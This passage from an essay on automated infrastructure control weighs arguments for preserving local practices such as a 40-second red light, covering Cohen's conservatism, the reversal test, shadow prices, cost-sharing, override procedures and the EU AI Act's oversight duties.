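Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Even if the sculptor could have broken it up and carved a more beautiful *Eve* from the same rare material, Cohen's view implies that he should have left *David* alone. Cohen also recognised personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress has for the bride. Another of his reasons for conservatism was that some things should be accepted as given, because the wish to control everything is itself objectionable.

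The bias has limits. In his review of Cohen's essays, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as a rule:

replace x with y only if value of y − value of x > Δ

Here Δ is the extra weight x gets for already existing. If the improvement is larger than Δ, replacement is right, although Cohen thought people should still regret the loss. He gave no figure for Δ. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disagrees with Cohen's refusal to say how much this consideration should count against others. An engineer who wanted to include such a bias in an objective would have to choose a number, even though a philosopher can leave it open.

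The argument is also awkward to apply to settings such as the length of a red light. People may cherish the market that a 40-second red light serves, the look of the street or the habit of stopping to talk halfway across, but few cherish the 40 seconds. Cohen's argument gives an operator reason to protect those things, and to keep the light at 40 seconds only as far as they depend on it. If a footbridge or a wider traffic island would preserve them equally well, the argument gives no reason to keep the signal's timing.

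### Objections to a bonus for existing

Some of Cohen's examples have a simpler explanation. Pugh and his co-authors change the story so that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and immediately thinks of something better. Destroying the new statue seems much less terrible than destroying *David*, though both exist and are beautiful. They conclude that a shared history explains much of the difference. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of these cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. An old market would then deserve more protection than one that opened last month, and a designer could in principle include a market's age in the controller's objective.

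Bader finds a more technical problem with adding a bonus for existence. Suppose a market hall is worth 10 and its existence adds 3. One possible replacement is worth 12 and another 14. The rule permits the second, an improvement of 4, but not the first, an improvement of only 2. If the council mistakenly builds the first anyway, that hall now counts as 15 because it exists, so the rule forbids replacing it with the better one. A controller with a fixed bonus for current settings would have the same problem, because a mistaken setting would receive the bonus as soon as someone installed it.

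The bonus can also work against a community that has just lost something. If a controller shortens District B's red light overnight, the faster street is the existing one by morning, and the bonus favours keeping it. Cohen accepted that his view favours a newly created valuable thing over restoring an old one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, considers this a serious flaw, since wanting to restore what has been lost seems typically conservative.

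Quigley instead argues for keeping things because people are attached to them. Losing something that has become part of one's life is painful, and people who always look for improvements may be less happy than those who are content. Attachment outlasts its object and fades gradually, so District B's residents would have a claim to their old crossing, but the claim would weaken over the years. This version suits infrastructure better, because an operator can ask people what they are attached to. It is also much closer to the welfare argument. It protects comfortable people's attachments as readily as anyone else's, as the dispute over Boston's school timetable showed.

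### Applying the reversal test to a slow street

A preference for existing things may also be a mistake. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of their examples, Californian electricity customers, some of whom had been receiving much more reliable service than others, chose among six combinations of reliability and price.

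| Customers' existing service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

The two groups can't both have been right about what electricity customers in general should prefer. The households may have differed, or may have adapted to their service by buying torches or generators. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that any one such study has other possible explanations, and they rely on a large body of similar findings.

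Preferring the status quo is not always an error, either. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings, and customers objected to losing the original. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that such a bias can be fully rational, because the existence of a valued thing may give people a reason to care about it that they wouldn't otherwise have.

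Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect an irrational preference for the status quo. If people think that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why its present value is better than those on either side. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view.

Suppose a controller proposes new signal timings that would raise the average traffic speed on a street from 20 to 25 miles per hour. Residents object, so the operator asks whether they would prefer 15. If they would, they pass the test, because they want slower traffic and not just the speed they are used to. If they reject 15 as well, they need a reason for preferring 20.

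The community may well have a reason to keep the speed it chose. Faster traffic makes collisions more dangerous, and slower traffic may make the bus useless, so the best speed could easily lie in between. Residents could also point to the trouble of adjusting to a change, although that trouble is temporary and the benefit would last. Or they could argue that the possible harm from faster traffic is much larger than the possible gain.

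How the street got its speed matters too. Bostrom and Ord argue that only a few values of any quantity can be better than the values just above and below them, so the current one probably isn't. This is convincing if the street is slow because of cobbles laid in 1890. It is much less convincing if residents tried 15, 20 and 25 and settled on 20, since they were looking for the best value. Bostrom and Ord make a similar allowance for the size of the human heart, which evolution has had time to adjust.

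Their double reversal test helps when people cite the cost or risk of change. Suppose frost damage is about to slow the street to 15, and the city retimes the signals to keep traffic moving at 20. Later it repairs the road, and with the new timings cars reach 25. If residents would then leave the street at 25, their objection to 25 today was probably status quo bias. If they would ask the city to restore the old timings and return to 20, their preference has passed a demanding test. In Bostrom and Ord's example, about raising human intelligence, returning to the old level would mean poisoning the water supply, which nobody would want.

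Passing the test doesn't prove the street should stay slow. A commuter who would welcome 25, and 30 even more, passes just as easily, and the test gives no way to weigh the commuter against the residents. It also considers only consequences, so it can't show whether residents have a right to decide. And because it needs a quantity that can go up or down, nobody can apply it directly to a household that wants electricity produced without breaking the Sabbath.

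Residents who fail the reversal test may still be attached to the street as it is. Bostrom and Ord would count their distress at a change among its consequences, but they also cite evidence that people overestimate how long such feelings last. If the change is easy to reverse, this is a good reason to try it for several months rather than decide based on how residents expect to feel.

### Which practices each argument protects

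The four arguments overlap at District B's crossing but diverge elsewhere:

| Argument | A costly choice that residents understand | A practice with a hidden function | An unjust arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Protected if residents gain more than others lose | Protected once someone measures the benefit | Protected if the winners gain enough |
| Self-government | Protected within the community's authority | Protected only if the community decided on it | Protected unless rights limit what a majority may do |
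| Local knowledge | Protected only during an inquiry | Protected until someone understands it | Protected only during an inquiry |
| Existing value | Protected if it preserves something people value | Protected only if it is also valuable in itself | Its valuable parts protected, such as a festival |

The last column matters because infrastructure often keeps old inequalities in place. For example, a few upstream families might always have taken water from a canal first, leaving the rest for everyone else, and a yearly festival might celebrate the arrangement. A controller could instead give every field an equal share.

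A simple sum of welfare might favour the old watering order if the upstream families cared about it intensely, or if the others had learned to expect little. The remedy is to guarantee each field a minimum of water before adding up preferences. Self-government would justify the old order only if the downstream families had a real say in it. Even if they did and were outvoted, their right to a basic share should limit what the majority could take. Local knowledge justifies only finding out whether the order protects the canal, for example by keeping the upper banks from drying out.

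Cohen's argument is harder to apply here. He was also a luck egalitarian, so he thought it unjust for some people to be worse off through bad luck, such as being born downstream. McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that this view conflicts with Cohen's conservatism, which holds that people should appreciate much of the world as they find it. Cohen's conservative bias covers only what is valuable, which can reduce the conflict. The festival could continue, perhaps with a different story, while the controller shared out the water equally.

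For District B, the case for a duty rests mainly on welfare and self-government. The welfare argument fails if the crossing harms outsiders more than it benefits residents, and the self-government argument fails if a body with authority over the whole network considers the crossing and decides against it. Until one of those things happens, the operator should keep the 40 seconds. The operator has no duty to preserve the closed factory's long green light, because no one wants it. At most, the operator should call to check that the factory has really closed.

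## Who pays for the difference, and when a controller may override it

An operator who agrees to keep District B's 40 seconds still has to write that decision into the software as a constraint, a weighted term in the objective, or a default that stands until evidence justifies changing it. All three can produce the same red light on an ordinary day, but they behave differently when traffic changes or somebody asks for an exception.

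### Constraint, weight or default

For example, a council might limit a residential street to 200 through vehicles an hour. Without the limit, a controller that minimises total delay would send 500.

If the limit is a constraint, the program may not exceed it. Nobody has to estimate what quiet is worth, and residents can check the result by counting cars. The drawback is that the program can't adapt to events its designers didn't plan for. If a flood closes the main road and they made no exception for floods, the program will hold the street at 200 while ambulances queue. Constraints can also conflict. If every street in the area has a limit and the limits add up to less than the traffic that has to get through, no timing plan can satisfy them all.

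A weighted term adds a penalty, measured in minutes of delay, to the objective for each through vehicle. The controller then admits a vehicle only if doing so saves drivers more time than the penalty. This lets the street take more traffic when the need is great, but somebody has to choose the penalty. If it is too low, the street fills with traffic without triggering an alarm, because the controller hasn't broken a rule.

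A default keeps the limit at 200 until the operator has evidence of a kind the council listed beforehand. The evidence might show that residents no longer want the limit, or that the probability anyone chose it is below a threshold, such as the 0.2 calculated earlier. This design allows mistakes to be corrected, but small exceptions can gradually undo the limit. A shop opening might justify ten more vehicles an hour, and a new bus timetable another ten. Each exception saves drivers time, and hardly any resident would notice ten more cars. After ten such exceptions, the street carries 300 vehicles an hour, though nobody proposed raising the limit by half. To prevent this, the operator can give every exception an end date, measure each new one against the original 200, and cap the total.

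### The shadow price of a quiet street

Each vehicle that the limit keeps out takes up room on other roads. If each one adds an average of 1.5 minutes to drivers' total travel time, keeping out 300 vehicles an hour adds 450 vehicle-minutes of travel every hour.

The shadow price is how much the objective would improve if a constraint were relaxed by one unit, in this case from 200 vehicles to 201. It is usually higher than the average cost. The first extra vehicle leaves the main road when its queues are longest, while the 500th makes almost no difference, since otherwise 500 would not be the best number. If the shadow price falls steadily from 3 minutes at 200 vehicles to zero at 500, the average is 1.5 minutes and the total is again 450. For a limit of K vehicles:

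shadow price = 0.01 × (500 − K)

total cost = ½ × 0.01 × (500 − K)²

| Limit (vehicles an hour) | Shadow price (minutes) | Total cost (vehicle-minutes an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 450 |
| 300 | 2 | 200 |
| 400 | 1 | 50 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many optimisation programs calculate shadow prices as a by-product. Engineers can also estimate one by running a traffic model with limits of 200 and 201 and comparing the total delay.

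The shadow price also converts a constraint into a weight. A penalty of 3 minutes per through vehicle makes the controller hold through traffic at 200 vehicles an hour, just as the limit does. As at District B's crossing, the two designs give different results when conditions change. If roadworks elsewhere mean that each vehicle saves an extra minute by using the street, the best number without any protection rises from 500 to 600. The constraint still holds traffic at 200, and the time drivers lose rises from 450 to 800 vehicle-minutes an hour. Under the penalty, traffic rises to 300 and the loss stays at 450. A community that chooses a constraint is therefore protecting its quiet however much time drivers lose, perhaps without realising it.

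### What residents can do with the figure

The council could publish the table every year and ask residents whether they still want the limit. A choice to renew it would then be deliberate, because residents would know how much travel time it adds. They may also find a new compromise, such as raising the limit to 300, which would remove 250 of the 450 vehicle-minutes but admit only a third of the extra traffic. If they decide the quiet isn't worth the added travel time, they can drop the limit without waiting for an outsider to force them.

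A fair notice would give the delay both as a total and per driver, because both figures are accurate but they leave different impressions. The limit adds seven and a half hours of driving time across all drivers every hour, which sounds extravagant. If 3,000 drivers share that delay, each loses nine seconds.

The figure also leaves out what the quiet is worth. With 500 households on and around the street, 450 vehicle-minutes comes to 54 seconds of driving time per household per hour. Residents can judge whether an hour of quiet is worth that much to them, but that can't be calculated from the traffic model. The figure is uncertain too, because it depends on a forecast of where the traffic goes. In London, some trips apparently disappeared when councils closed side streets, so a model that assumed every driver would take another route would have overstated the added driving time.

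Residents who seldom drive at rush hour would also lose nothing by renewing the limit, even if its cost doubled.

### Costs to members, neighbours and the whole network

The community bears some of the burden. Residents who want a slow street also drive on it, and the households in Bnei Brak pay for their own Sabbath electricity. An operator has no reason to charge them again. The burden is a concern when it falls on members who voted against the practice or who can't afford their share.

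Harm to neighbours is different because it tends to be concentrated. If 100 of the 300 diverted vehicles use the next street, its residents get the noise that the first street avoided. Paying them is an awkward remedy, since first-street residents who insist that their own quiet is worth more than drivers' time can hardly tell their neighbours to accept a small payment for losing theirs. The council could instead protect both streets, or require the neighbours' agreement before it sets the limit.

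Everyone on the network shares the rest of the cost, and paying 3,000 drivers for nine seconds each would cost more than the time is worth. The community could pay into the network's maintenance fund instead. At $20 an hour of driving time, the limit costs $150 an hour. If it applies for 1,000 rush hours a year, that is $150,000, or $300 for each of the 500 households.

The bill is harder to divide when several communities want the same thing. Suppose two parallel streets each want a limit. Either limit alone adds only 450 vehicle-minutes of travel time an hour, because drivers can use the other street, but both together add 1,500. Charging each street for 450 leaves 600 unpaid, while charging the second street for everything its limit adds makes it pay for 1,050 just because it applied later. The Shapley value, a common solution in cost-sharing theory, averages what each street would pay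 if it came first and if it came second, so each pays for 750.

### Expensive tastes

Whether a community should pay at all is a version of an old dispute about equality. In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised the idea that a just society should make everyone equally satisfied with their lives. He imagined a man in such a society, Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for luxuries such as plovers' eggs and rare claret. Louis then needs more money than other people to be as satisfied as they are, and people with cheaper tastes would have to pay for it.

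Dworkin thought this unfair. He believed people are entitled to equal shares of resources, and that Louis may spend his share on eggs if he accepts having less of everything else. To define an equal share, Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on an island. The price of each item depends on how much others want it. The shadow price of a quiet street similarly measures what drivers give up so that residents can have it.

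In a 1989 reply, G. A. Cohen agreed that Louis should pay, but only because Louis chose to develop his taste and could have avoided it. Many people can't help what they like. In Cohen's example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul's life is less pleasant through no fault of his own, so Cohen would subsidise his photography.

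Dworkin answered that people identify with most of their tastes. Paul wouldn't take a pill to stop loving photography, so it would be odd, he argued, for Paul to call that love bad luck. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have. Cohen replied that Paul can be glad of his taste and still regret its price. Cohen's reply fits some communities well. A religious household in Bnei Brak doesn't regret keeping the Sabbath, but it may well regret that Sabbath electricity costs more.

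In a hypothetical case, a rich suburb and a poor village both have the 200-vehicle limit and both receive the $150,000 bill. People moved to the suburb for its quiet. The villagers have always used their street to trade and to sit in the evening, and few of them have gardens.

| | Rich suburb | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's view | It should pay, because it has at least a fair share of resources | It should pay only once it has a fair share |
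| Cohen's view | It should pay, because its residents chose an expensive place and are better off overall | Others should pay, as far as the villagers couldn't help wanting what they want |

Dworkin and Cohen would agree about the suburb, and neither would simply charge the village for its quiet. Dworkin would correct the village's poverty and then let it decide whether quiet was the best use of its money. They would disagree in practice if the village became as rich as the average town but kept its custom. Dworkin would then charge it in full, while Cohen would still see a reason for a subsidy.

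Cohen's view is harder to administer. An operator can't easily find out which tastes people could have avoided, and a subsidy would reward communities for claiming that they couldn't have avoided theirs. It also treats 500 households as if they had one history, although some families in the suburb grew up there and some in the village arrived last year. Dworkin's view needs less information about people's characters, but it depends on a fair distribution of resources that no traffic department can create. Until that exists, charging the full price lets the suburb buy quiet that the village can't afford.

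A network could get closer to Dworkin's auction by giving every community of the same size an equal allowance of delay. If the allowance were 200 vehicle-minutes an hour, the suburb and the village could each have a limit of 300 without paying, and District B could keep its crossing using only half its allowance. A community that wanted more delay would pay for the excess. The suburb would still find it easier to pay, so the council could also set a maximum that no community could exceed, even by paying.

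### When an override is defensible

Serious harm to outsiders is one ground for overriding a community's choice, even if the community pays its share. The street limit might send lorries past a school or hold up ambulances, endangering people who had no vote on it. Ordinary delay shouldn't qualify, because an operator can make any small loss look serious by adding it up. If 3,000 drivers a day each lose nine seconds, the total is about 2,700 hours a year.

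An economist would object that 7,500 hours is a real loss however thinly it is spread, and that ignoring small harms lets a community impose a very large total. That is a good reason for the council to reconsider the limit or charge for it, but not for software to suspend it one afternoon. The delay is small and predictable, so the decision can wait until the council meets.

A controller may also override a community's choice to protect the rights of the community's own members. A village may vote to stop its pumps at midday although one resident has a home dialysis machine that needs a steady supply of water. The vote doesn't entitle the majority to endanger her. The objection is that outsiders who dislike a custom can nearly always find a member who needs protecting from it. An operator can reduce this risk by publishing a short list of basic entitlements and acting on complaints from members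 themselves. Members may be afraid to complain, as Valencia's organic growers had reason to be, so the operator should accept complaints in confidence. It should also look for a narrow remedy, which in the village might be a water tank at the resident's house.

A burst main or a sudden loss of generating capacity may require the controller to act within seconds, leaving no time to consult anybody. But the operator decides what counts as an emergency and may benefit from defining it broadly. A shortage that returns every August is closer to a planning failure. A measured trigger, such as water pressure below a stated level, leaves less room for interpretation than the word "emergency". But a company that has built too little capacity will reach the trigger more often, so somebody should also ask whether the company could have prevented the shortage.

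### Conditions for using the power

An override should also follow a procedure that people can check. The council should declare the grounds and triggers in advance, so that people don't first learn of an override while it is happening, as Xcel's customers did when they found their thermostats locked during a heatwave. If a flood closes the main road, the controller could then raise the street's limit from 200 to 500 for six hours. The old limit should return automatically afterward, because an override that somebody must remember to cancel can become permanent.

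The controller should record the trigger, the times, the number of vehicles and the name of anyone who approved the change. Residents should get a same-day explanation that mentions the flood and not just a fault code.

Compensation can be in kind. Six hours at the higher limit admits up to 1,800 extra vehicles, and a limit of 170 for the next 60 hours would keep out the same number. Germany compensates people beforehand, by lowering network charges for owners whose devices the network operator may limit. In either case, the operator may start to override whenever it is willing to compensate people, so compensation can't replace the requirement to have a valid ground.

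Finally, someone other than the operator should review each override. The reviewer should also look at overrides together, because repeated overrides can erode a community's choice, just as small exceptions can. If the street floods for a third time in a year, the council should decide openly whether a limit of 200 still makes sense.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the main law on AI in infrastructure. It places special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems are classified as high-risk because a failure or malfunction could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary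 social and economic activity, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. A controller that shortens District B's red light to 20 seconds has not failed in that sense.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

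The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A city that already runs AI signals could therefore have more than three years before the duties apply to it.

It is also uncertain which controllers count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the July amendment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission page of examples, lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and systems that give some road users priority, as high-risk. Software that forecasts electricity demand or only analyses traffic flow is outside the category.

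The July amendment makes it less clear how traffic lights are classified. Under its explanatory text, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function. But a component counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. The maker of a signal controller could argue that its product only reduces delay and that separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights. A regulator could answer that a malfunction at a busy junction is dangerous anyway. Under the draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald, the category covers only operators that a government has designated as critical entities, so the same software could be high-risk in one town but not in another.

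For systems that do qualify, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires human overseers who can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Their oversight must aim to prevent risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. An overseer could use these powers to restore District B's 40 seconds, but the article doesn't require it, and residents have no say in who the overseer is. An overseer could also use them to set aside a limit that the controller had been respecting.

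Two other provisions might have helped residents, but both expressly exclude the infrastructure category. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and describe how people can complain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI.

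None of these provisions protects a local preference as such. Unlike a wish to cross without hurrying, a crossing time too short for a wheelchair user might raise safety or disability-rights questions. Local rules or the software contract have to protect that wish. McCann FitzGerald note that critical entities can use procurement documents to require suppliers to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. A council could likewise use its procurement documents to require that the controller store District B's 40-second crossing time, record every departure from it and restore it afterwards.
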